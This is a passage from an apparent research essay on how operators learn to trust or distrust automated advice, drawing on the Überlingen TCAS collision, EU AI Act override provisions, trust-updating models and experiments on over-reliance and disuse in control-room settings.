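The controller did not know about the TCAS commands. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb", but the captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down", and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

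Either instruction to the Tupolev could have worked if the Boeing had done the opposite. Descending was dangerous only because TCAS had told the Boeing to descend, and the Tupolev's crew could not see that command. When two machines coordinate their commands, a pilot who overrides one also defeats the other, even if the override looks sensible from that pilot's cockpit. This coordination is a stronger reason to comply than the machine's accuracy.

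Pilots had received guidance on this conflict before the accident. In 1997 ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, circulated training objectives instructing them to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction contradicted it. But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found ambiguity in the international rules, which regulators and manufacturers interpreted differently. A crew with 36 seconds left does not have time to resolve such an ambiguity.

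The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path.

Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could fail to reverse a command when two aircraft moved up or down together within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1, approved in 2008, detects this movement and can reverse the command to the crew that is complying if at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four remain.

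A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had followed the same pattern, with one crew obeying the controller and the other obeying TCAS. Late manoeuvres by sight prevented a collision, but 100 people were injured. Human judgement can therefore still save an aircraft after the procedure has failed, but that is a poor reason to let people weigh their own judgement against the procedure from the start.

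### A legal duty to allow overrides

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

The duty does not yet apply. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including Article 14, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The final amendments are now in force and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), move the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include AI as a safety component in running electricity supply and road traffic. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, the date is now August 2028, according to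 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 14 does not govern TCAS, which is rule-based equipment under aviation law, but the comparison matters for future systems that give commands on a similar timescale. The two approaches are compatible on paper, because a pilot can physically ignore a resolution advisory and the Act requires the ability to override, not its regular use. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that refuses an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". But a pilot with five seconds to respond has almost no basis for deciding when to refuse. For a grid operator in the same position, an override button would satisfy the wording of the law but add little safety.

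Settling the exceptions beforehand is more useful. A stall or ground-proximity warning takes precedence over a resolution advisory, so the pilot only has to recognise the warning and apply a known priority. Designers can also automate the response. On many newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre while the pilot watches and can take over. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because that manoeuvre looks like flying towards the threat, though this is a guess.

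Investigators, regulators and airlines provide the most thorough oversight, since they have months instead of seconds. They can compare the commands with recorded flight paths, retrain crews and correct the software, but this is slow. In the five years after Überlingen, European monitoring found eight more cases of the flaw in the reversal logic, while crews were still instructed to comply with the commands.

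It also depends on a task narrow enough for developers to test exhaustively and on software that stays fixed between approvals. A grid assistant that proposes new switch combinations in conditions nobody has simulated meets neither requirement. Telling operators to comply with it at once would remove their check without an earlier one to replace it. If an action can't wait for a person, it is safer to limit the system in advance to a small set of tested actions.

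## How observed outcomes teach operators when to trust advice

Operators have to learn from a system's record how far to trust it when nobody can test it exhaustively before it enters service. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the classic experiment on this kind of learning, which John Lee and Neville Moray ran in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gently while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

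Faults also affected trust over several trials, as Lee (1992) reports in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust as depending on the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault had just occurred.

Participants' trust predicted their behavior, although they were deciding whether to let an automatic controller run rather than whether to accept a single recommendation. In a later experiment in the dissertation, trust in the three automatic controllers, confidence in one's own manual control and individual biases together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. Muir and Moray likewise found that operators rejected automation they distrusted and did the work by hand. Operators also monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so they may miss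 the next failure and not learn from it.

### Updating trust after each outcome

A simple model describes this learning with two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) treat a person's trust in a robot at any moment as a draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve between 0 and 1. The average of this distribution is α/(α + β). Each success by the robot adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β.

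Suppose a controller starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and a failure counts three times as much as a success (w_s = 1, w_f = 3).

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After five successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| After one failure | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |
| After 20 more successes | 33 | 5 | 0.87 |

The failure undoes more than the five successes achieved, and it takes about 20 more to repair. In general, the number of successes needed to restore trust after one failure is

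$$n = \frac{\alpha\, w_f}{\beta\, w_s}$$

with α and β taken just before the failure. A long good record makes the fall smaller but the repair longer. If the controller had seen 100 successes instead of five, the failure would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.96, but it would take 162 successes to get back to 0.98.

Trust can fall sharply after a fault even if people give failures no extra weight. If w_f were also 1, a failure after the first five successes would still lower trust by 0.054, while another success would raise it by only 0.008. Failures are more surprising when a machine is usually right, so they should move an unbiased learner's trust more. Yang and colleagues found that trust fell by between 3.7 and 5.0 points on a 100-point scale after wrong advice and rose by between 1.2 and 1.9 after right advice. Either extra weight or surprise could explain that difference. Guo and Yang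 provide better evidence for extra weight, because they estimated w_s and w_f for each person and found that w_f was generally larger.

The model also predicts where trust will settle if the machine's reliability, r, stays the same:

$$\text{trust}_{\infty} = \frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With the controller's weights, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. This is too low as an estimate of the machine's reliability, but it could be a reasonable level of trust if failures do far more harm than successes do good.

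Real ratings follow a similar pattern. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which an aid helped them pick out the pictures they had seen. Nobody told them how reliable the aid was, but they learned after each trial whether their final answer was correct. Their final trust ratings averaged 57 when the aid was right 70% of the time, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. The formula gives these numbers if a failure weighs about 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. This is only a rough fit, because 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle and a trust rating isn't strictly a probability.

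Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of steering drones as the drones searched for threats. They fitted the model's weights to each person's trust ratings from the first ten trials, then gave it a new rating every tenth trial. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for adapted versions of two earlier models. The model was a poor fit for some people whose trust swung up and down without settling, and for four who almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. It also assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure and that the person learns which immediately.

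### What operators carry over from earlier tools

Operators have expectations of a new assistant before they use it. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much of this field builds on, Lee and See (2004) explain that initial trust depends on experience of similar situations, some of it second-hand, such as colleagues' gossip about a system.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports survey answers from 15 Nordic grid operators. They regarded automation as essential because an increasingly volatile power system needs more active balancing, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Past experience of having too many tools, and of outdated ones, influenced these worries and contributed to their hesitation. Answers from 15 operators can't show how common this is or how much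 it affects decisions, but they suggest that bad experiences with earlier tools can make operators distrust a new one.

The model represents this inheritance as the starting values of α and β, and their size matters as well as their ratio. Suppose two operators both start with trust of 0.5, but one has α and β of 4 after little experience and the other has 40 and 40 after years of mixed results. Twenty successes raise the first operator's trust to 0.86 and the second's only to 0.60. The second operator's trust rises less because they add the new tool's results to a long record from earlier tools. If the new tool is different, the operator needs a reason to start a new count, such as an account of what has changed.

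Experience with older systems can also raise trust. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. They also cite field research in which factory operators who had already worked with computers accepted new systems more readily.

### Average trust and knowledge of the risky cases

The model uses one number for trust in the whole machine, so it describes how much an operator trusts advice on average, not which advice the operator should doubt. It leaves out what Lee and See call specificity. Trust is specific if it differs between parts of a system and changes when the situation makes the machine more or less capable.

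Suppose the turn advisor makes 80 recommendations in clear weather, two of them wrong, and 20 near storms, eight of them wrong. It is right 90% of the time overall. A controller who starts with counts of 8 and 2 and keeps a single tally ends with trust of 0.75 in every recommendation. With separate tallies, the controller's trust ends at 0.91 for clear weather and 0.43 near storms. Checking only the 20 storm recommendations would then cover eight of the ten errors. With a single tally, the controller can't tell which recommendations are riskier and would have to check all 100 to cover them.

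To keep separate counts, though, the controller has to notice that the failures all happened during storms. An outcome shows only that a recommendation failed, so the controller also needs some visible feature of the case to connect with the failure. Explanations could help by providing one. If they list the data behind each recommendation, the controller may eventually notice that the bad recommendations all omitted weather.

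### Experiments with outcome feedback

Few experiments have varied outcome feedback directly. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest covered here. It appeared at a 2024 conference as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. In two online experiments with 800 and 711 people, participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first made predictions for 12 couples alone, two of them for practice, then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their own.

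Some participants saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered to the AI in general, some saw the factors behind that particular prediction, and some saw neither. Within each of these groups, half learned after each revised prediction what the couple had actually decided. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

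Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI prediction of 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of 0.5.

Feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by roughly half as much or less, and the increase was significant in only one of four comparisons. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more should have improved their accuracy. However, feedback did so significantly only in the first experiment, and the charts had no detectable benefit for accuracy in either experiment.

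The combined results suggest that the gain was small because feedback taught people to move further towards the AI's advice in general, but not when to do so. In the terms used for accept-or-reject decisions, this is closer to a change in acceptance bias than in discrimination. Among people who saw no charts, the advice improved 57% of predictions whether or not they received feedback, and worsened 23% with feedback and 21% without. The changes were larger with feedback, however. When a prediction improved, the error shrank by 43% with feedback and 31% without, and when it got worse, the error grew by 72% with feedback and 62% without.

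Ten or so couples may be too few to learn more than that, and the feedback was noisy. If the AI gives a couple a 70% chance and they decline, its prediction wasn't necessarily bad. Participants still seem to have reacted to single outcomes. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that people who did worse because they had followed the AI relied on it less for the next couple, which tended to make their next prediction less accurate.

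### Explanations with and without feedback

Ahn and colleagues found no sign that charts and feedback worked better together than separately. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It re-analyses 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with an AI usually do worse than the better of the two would alone.

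They expressed the result of each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between the combination and the better of the two working alone, in standard deviations. A positive g means the combination did better.

| Studies with AI explanations | g | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

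In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes whether the AI is reliable. This fits the storm example, where the explanation provides the feature and the outcome shows what it means. It may also explain why so many of the explanation experiments in earlier sections had disappointing results, since people who never learn the right answer can't tell which explanations accompany bad advice.

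The evidence is weak, however. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and is based on few results. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't. The studies with feedback may have used easier tasks, better displays or a different balance of skill between person and machine. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 such differences one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same each time, but combinations of these differences or unrecorded ones could still explain it.

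Ahn's experiments may conflict with this result because participants had less to learn from. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow individual trials, people moved towards a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals. Ahn's bar chart of what matters in speed dating may not have helped people tell good predictions from bad ones. But Ahn's is the randomised comparison, so the benefit of combining explanations with outcome feedback remains a plausible hypothesis.

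### A good record and a bad recommendation

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use a machine's record when it matters. In the most informative of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic. They then received advice on five of the questions from a language model that argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned. On the first four of those five, the model was either always right or always wrong, and half the students learned the correct answer after each one.

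The fifth question was always one that the participant had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants switched to its answer after a conversation.

| | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

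Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% isn't significant, but with feedback it made a large one. All four figures measure over-reliance, because the advice was wrong every time. Feedback made people less likely to follow this advice if their assistant had been bad, and more likely to if it had been good. People with a good assistant had learned its average reliability accurately, but that didn't help them when it was wrong, and two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of.

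A control-room recommendation is usually brief, so it more closely resembles another condition of the experiment, in which participants saw only a one-line statement of the "correct" answer. These hints persuaded far fewer people. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had been right before and 6% followed one that had been wrong, while without feedback the figures were 19% and 16%. The similar pattern suggests that people can learn from a source's record without any conversation.

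Participants who got no feedback had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they didn't apply what they had noticed to later conversations. A participant who doubted an argument but never found out whether the doubt was justified had no firm reason to trust the assistant less.

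Feedback was also slow to overcome people's initial trust. In the first experiment, which used a question the participant was unsure about, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people who had seen every correct answer. In the second, which gave no feedback, the figure was 89%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting the assistant and then lose trust, rather than starting out suspicious and gaining it. The participants were psychology students with nothing at stake, and the assistant was told to be persuasive, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to operators.

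### Why control rooms teach poorly

In most of these experiments, participants saw the right answer within seconds on every trial. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well when feedback is accurate and prompt and the task has visible features that predict the outcome. Control room operators often work without accurate or prompt feedback and without such features.

Failures are rare, so luck strongly affects what each operator learns. If a machine is wrong once in every 100 recommendations, about 37% of operators will see no error in their first 100, and about 8% will see three or more. Starting from 8 and 2, trust reaches 0.98 for operators who have seen no errors and about 0.91 for an operator who has seen three, although the machine is the same. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it feels, because a machine that is wrong 5% of the time still has nearly a 5% chance of getting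 60 in a row right. By the time an operator has seen enough errors to recognise a pattern, the supplier may have updated the software so that the pattern no longer holds.

Many effects also arrive late. A planner who approves tomorrow's switching plan may be at home when the grid runs on it, and by then the wind will have changed and other operators will have made their own adjustments. If a line overloads, the plan may or may not be the cause. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on AI advice in general can be delayed, mixed with the effects of other causes, or missing.

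Bad advice often turns out well. If a recommended turn leaves too little margin for a change in the wind and the wind doesn't change, the aircraft pass safely and the controller counts the advice as a success. Pilots who ignore collision-avoidance commands usually come to no harm either, which falsely reassures them. A good result softens people's judgement even when they know the advice was wrong, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. In the picture experiment, when the aid gave bad advice to people who had started with the right answer, their trust in it fell by 5.0 points if the advice led them to a wrong final answer, but by only 3.7 if they ended up right.

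Finally, operators don't see what would have happened if they had followed the advice they rejected. In the worked example at the start, the machine was right 80 times in 100, and the operator accepted 72 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones. Because the operator rejected the other 12 wrong ones, 90% of the accepted recommendations were right, which makes the machine look better than it is. If only a quarter of the wrong actions do visible harm, the operator sees two failures in 80 and may conclude that the machine is right 97.5% of the time. That impression gives the operator good reason to check less, which would let through errors that checking used to stop.

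Distrust can sustain itself in the opposite way, because an operator who refuses everything from a tool adds nothing to α or β. Trust then stays where it was, even if the tool has since become excellent. The hesitant Nordic operators could be in this position if they avoid new tools because of the old ones. Lee found that operators monitored untrusted automation more often, but monitoring helps only when the automation is running. If nobody carries out a recommendation, there is no outcome to observe.

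### Measuring margins as well as failures

Operators could learn faster if they compared each forecast with the outcome instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Suppose the software predicts that two aircraft will pass 6.4 miles apart, and they pass at 5.3. This breaks no rule, so a controller who counts only failures records a success. But the forecast was off by 1.1 miles, and a few more errors in the same direction would show that the software overestimates separation. Over a hundred accepted turns, a controller might see one loss of separation or none, but could measure the forecast error every time.

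The software could sort these errors by weather, sector or age of the wind data, which would reduce the need to keep separate counts. This argument rests on arithmetic, not on an experiment with operators. The method works only for quantities that the system forecasts and later measures, so it wouldn't expose a problem the display never covered. Operators would see the results between shifts or in a briefing, since they have no time for them while deciding.

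### Simulators and replays

A simulator can show operators failures they seldom see at work, with the outcome a minute later instead of the next day. In the picture experiment, in-person participants completed 40 trials in about nine minutes on average, which was enough for their trust to differ with the aid's reliability. Training also improved pilots' compliance with collision-avoidance commands in Pritchett and Fleming's simulator study.

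But a simulator with many failures can teach trainees to expect too many at work. If the machine is wrong in 30% of training scenarios, the model with the earlier weights predicts that trust will settle at 0.44. If the same machine is right 99% of the time at work, trust should eventually settle at 0.97, so trainees would start the job far too suspicious and might reject a lot of good advice before their trust rose. Trainers could tell trainees the real failure rate and use the extra failures to teach what those failures have in common, such as missing weather data, because that pattern holds however rare the failures are.

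Replay can estimate the outcomes of rejected advice. Engineers can take the recorded traffic from a shift, apply the recommendation that the controller rejected and simulate what the aircraft would have done. A controller who rejected ten recommendations might learn that eight would have worked as well as what he or she did instead. These results are still predictions, and if the replay uses the same aircraft model as the advice, it will repeat that model's errors. It can at least use the actual winds instead of the forecast.

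### After-action reviews

Operators may need more than a replay to find out why a machine failed. To assess its soldiers' training, the U.S. Army developed the after-action review, a guided discussion of what should have happened, what did happen and why. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found such reviews beneficial. Those studies concerned reviews of human decisions, so Khanna and colleagues adapted the method to AI.

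A facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's goal. For each decision, the facilitator then goes over what was supposed to happen, and the reviewer identifies what did happen, describes why, and writes down what they learned. At the end, the reviewer draws general lessons from all the decisions.

Khanna and colleagues tested this with people who knew the kind of strategy game the AI agent was playing. Everyone had a replay and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, and had to find the faults in that reasoning. People who followed the review process located faults more precisely and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any given fault. Since both groups had the replay and the explanation, the advantage came from the procedure. This is encouraging for organisations that already keep full recordings but rarely review them.

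The experiment measured whether people could find faults, not whether they made better decisions about the agent's next move as a result. A game has clear rules and a short history, whereas a grid incident may involve several control rooms and contractors. An operator who learns in a review that the assistant overlooks storms still has to remember this months later, with 150 seconds to decide.

Reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely after learning that it happened. A controller who has just watched two aircraft come too close will probably find the faulty turn obvious, and may expect to spot the next one easily. One remedy would be to stop the replay at the decision and have the controller accept or reject the recommendation again before seeing the result. The controller would then practise making the judgement and get feedback on it.

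If an organisation reviews only its accidents and near misses, its operators will learn about the wrong advice that did harm, but not about the wrong advice that turned out well or the good advice they refused. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary recommendations, both accepted and rejected, would correct for this. It would take staff time even when nothing had gone wrong, and most of the sampled advice would turn out to be sound, which operators also need to know.

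## What operators do after the machine makes an error

Suppose the turn advisor has been right 60 times in a row and then recommends a turn into a storm. One controller relies on the machine too much and accepts the turn without noticing the error. Another notices and rejects the turn, but then relies on the machine too little, rejecting the next few recommendations even though they are sound.

The same person can experience both failures in turn. When the machine has a long record of good advice, the controller checks it less and misses an error. After learning of the error, the controller trusts the machine less and rejects good advice. Telling operators to be more careful might help with the first failure, but would probably make the second one worse.

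### Errors missed during a steady run

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment on missed errors. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The share it missed stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

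After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps a change in the routine's performance reminded the others to keep looking.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the malfunctions that the automated routine missed very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. People with several tasks probably caught fewer because they gave their attention to the tasks the routine wasn't doing. Boredom seems an unlikely cause, since watching gauges alone is duller than flying as well. An air traffic controller with six other aircraft to handle is in a similar position.

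The participants watched an automatic process and were not asked to approve its results. The experiment is therefore closer to management by veto than to management by consent.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures had a larger effect than correct recommendations on people's trust and on their tendency to follow the aid without checking it. This supports letting trainees experience a failure before they rely on a new tool, though the failure will also lower their trust in the tool's correct advice.

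Evidence from nursing suggests that operators can miss a machine's errors even in cases they find easy. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses judged how concerned to be about patients, with or without an AI's predictions. When the predictions were most misleading, the nurses performed 96% to 120% worse than they did alone. The studies measured how well nurses distinguished emergencies from other cases, so a fall of 100% means they no longer distinguished them at all, and a larger fall means they tended to be more concerned about the non-emergencies.

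The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but the nurses misclassified those cases when shown a misleading prediction. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Operators who are skilled at a task may therefore not use that skill to check the machine.

### Good advice rejected after a visible error

The standard evidence on the second failure is *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, university students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a U.S. Army base, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

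This reaction can lead to more mistakes. If an aid is wrong on 10 slides in 100 and a student working alone would get 20 wrong, the student should still follow the aid. But the student clearly sees and can remember the aid's errors, and may underestimate their own.

The students kept trusting the aid if the experimenters told them why it might err. But this explanation raised trust and reliance even when they weren't warranted. A plausible reason for a mistake can make it seem excusable without helping people spot later ones.

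Distrust can also outlast its cause, as it may when operators avoid a new tool because of an old one. *Most people don't trust automation* is a researcher's account of an experiment in which the automation's reliability changed over time. It explains that people who had come to distrust the automation, and who got no direct feedback on its performance, became less and less likely to check how it was doing. A supplier who fixes a fault in a grid assistant can't assume that operators will discover the fix themselves.

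### Which errors cost the most trust

In the trust-updating formula, an early failure causes a larger drop in trust than a late one, but the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. An early error therefore does the most damage if it makes the operator stop using the tool, because later successes can't then restore trust.

Some research suggests that late errors damage trust more than early ones. Freel and colleagues (2025), in a paper on how AI errors erode trust, cite work on recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight than earlier ones. The timing of the questionnaire could explain part of this effect, because trust has no time to recover from an error that comes just before it.

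The studies they cite also have mixed findings on whether the severity of an error affects how much trust is lost. Some suggest that people tolerate small mistakes but may never forgive a serious one, and others that any noticeable error does about the same damage. If small errors are as damaging as large ones, a misspelt waypoint could reduce control room operators' trust in a tool as much as a dangerous turn.

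In experiments on spotting targets, people lost more trust in an aid that missed targets they could easily see than in one that missed difficult targets. The usual explanation is that people take a miss on an easy target as a sign that the aid is generally incompetent.

That inference is sound under some conditions. Suppose there are two kinds of aid, equally common, with these invented error rates.

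| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 1% | 10% |
| Poor aid | 10% | 30% |

A single error on a hard case raises the chance that the aid is poor from 50% to 75%, while an error on an easy case raises it to 91%. This justifies the extra distrust after an easy error, but only if the cases that are easy for people are also easy for the machine. If good and poor aids both got 5% of the cases people find easy wrong, an error on one of them would leave the chance at 50%. Modern AI systems often fail at things people find simple and succeed at things people find hard, so an operator who judges them as they would a colleague may draw the wrong conclusion.

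In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis and colleagues (2026) planted errors in diagrams that a generative AI produced for 577 people. The error rate was 10%, 30% or 50%, and the errors were in either the easier or the harder diagrams. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors in easier diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors in harder ones.

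The older results could be out of date, or drawing diagrams could be too different from spotting targets for the results to be compared. Yang and colleagues' picture experiment found a weak effect that agrees with the older results: trust fell marginally more after an aid's error if the person had got the answer right alone. On balance, the evidence that easy errors damage trust more than other errors is weaker than it used to be. The nursing results complicate this further, because an easy error can only damage trust if the operator notices it.

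A warning system can miss a real problem or give a false alarm. Controllers learn to ignore a conflict detector's alerts if it often gives false alarms, and to keep watching the radar when it is silent if it misses real conflicts. Early research treated these as separate effects, but later experiments found that false alarms caused both.

False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. The controller investigates the alert and finds no conflict, whereas a miss produces no alert to investigate. A detector with equal numbers of false alarms and misses might therefore become known mainly for its false alarms.

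But in a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found no evidence that the type of error affected people's willingness to follow the AI. The participants weren't medical experts and may have seen no reason to treat the two errors differently. A controller has a strong reason to do so, because a missed conflict could lead to a collision, while a false alarm might waste only a few seconds.

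### A clearer display for a less reliable aid

If people reject good advice because they remember bad advice, a display that lets them judge each recommendation separately should help. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in their 2023 experiment with the uninhabited-vehicle task. The aid was fully correct in 65% of missions for about half of the 193 participants and in 90% for the others. The experimenters told the first group that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the second that it was "highly reliable", so participants were responding to a description as well as to experience.

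Half of each group had the medium display and half had the high display, which also shows the conditions and sums behind the aid's scores. With the medium display, people with the less reliable aid scored fewer hits, and the published statistics imply a gap of roughly nine percentage points. With the high display, the gap was about two points and no longer significant.

The high display therefore removed most of the penalty for a poor record, but people still trusted the less reliable aid less. Trust averaged 2.30 out of 5 for that aid and 3.14 for the more reliable one, and the gap was large with both displays. People could think poorly of the aid in general and still accept its good advice, which is desirable.

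Gegoff and colleagues describe this as protection against disuse, but they defined hits strictly and counted a response as a miss if the participant sent the right vehicle but wrongly suspected the data. Some of the nine points may therefore reflect unfounded suspicion rather than rejected advice. The pattern held on the 90 missions that were identical for both aids, so differences between missions don't explain it.

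The display did not prevent the opposite error, accepting wrong advice. People with the high display rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid but only 65% from the more reliable one. The planned comparison of these figures was significant (p = .02), but the overall tests were not, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the better aid looked at the extra information less closely. The study did not track eye movements, so people may instead have looked at the information and misunderstood it.

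People can be less vigilant with a better aid and still follow wrong advice less often, because the aid gives less of it. At most 12 of the 120 missions with the better aid came with wrong advice, and at most 42 with the poorer one. At those maximums, participants would have followed wrong advice about four times with the better aid and ten times with the poorer one. A buyer should still prefer the better aid, even though its users catch a smaller share of its errors.

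### Lowering trust only where the machine is weak

The turn advisor in the previous section made most of its errors near storms. The table adds an invented error rate for the controller's own plans.

| Situation | Recommendations | Wrong | Machine's error rate | Controller's own error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Near a storm | 20 | 8 | 40% | 15% |

A controller who accepts every recommendation makes 90 right decisions in 100. One who stops trusting the machine after an error and always uses their own plan makes 85. One who follows the machine in clear weather and their own plan near storms makes 95. Storms probably make the controller's job harder too, but the last policy is still best if the controller errs less than 40% of the time near them.

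A milder loss of trust doesn't help much either. Suppose a wary controller rejects 20 recommendations in 100, spread evenly over all situations. On average, 18 of those are sound and two are wrong. A second controller, who instead rejects only the 20 storm recommendations, turns down 12 sound ones and eight wrong ones. The first controller has a d′ of zero, while the second has a d′ of about 1.95, which is higher than that of the operator in the opening example, even though the second controller doesn't examine any recommendations.

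Asking people to be sceptical of all advice is meant to lower their trust generally, and it has a poor record. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments in which some participants were told to remain sceptical and check each piece of advice, while others only received information. The instruction improved discrimination in one experiment. In the other three, it had no effect or a slight tendency to make discrimination worse. Participants received the instruction only once, at the start, so a stronger or repeated one might do more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, however, reports that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias.

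Telling people where the machine is weak looks more promising. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people supervised a changing system with an AI's support. One group learned about a specific weakness of the AI, including where it could lead to errors, and another used the AI without this information. In the second experiment, the task was more demanding and an additional group worked without AI.

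The informed group performed better, particularly when the AI erred. In the more demanding experiment, people with AI support also did better than those working by hand. After using the system, the two AI groups trusted it about equally. This would be expected if the information changed trust in only one situation, but a single overall rating isn't enough to confirm this.

This is some of the best evidence for operators, because the task kept changing while people worked and the benefit appeared where the AI was wrong. In most of the experiments described earlier, explanations mainly helped people accept correct advice. The main limitation is that Rieger and colleagues knew the AI's weakness and could describe it in advance. A real system may have several weaknesses, and its developers may not have found them all.

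Dzindolet's students also learned why their aid might err, but they sometimes trusted it too much as a result. One possible reason for the difference is that operators can't always see the cause of an error in the case at hand. "The software can misjudge weather" explains a past mistake, while "the software ignores storms that formed in the last ten minutes" also gives the controller something to look for.

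### When the machine estimates its own weak spots

If developers can't list the weaknesses by hand, they can use software to look for them. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained a decision tree on the model's successes and failures. The tree sorted people into groups by features such as age and education, and the researchers could calculate how often the model was right for each group.

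In one study, 272 people recruited online each made 40 predictions, after ten practice predictions. Participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right. The AI was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
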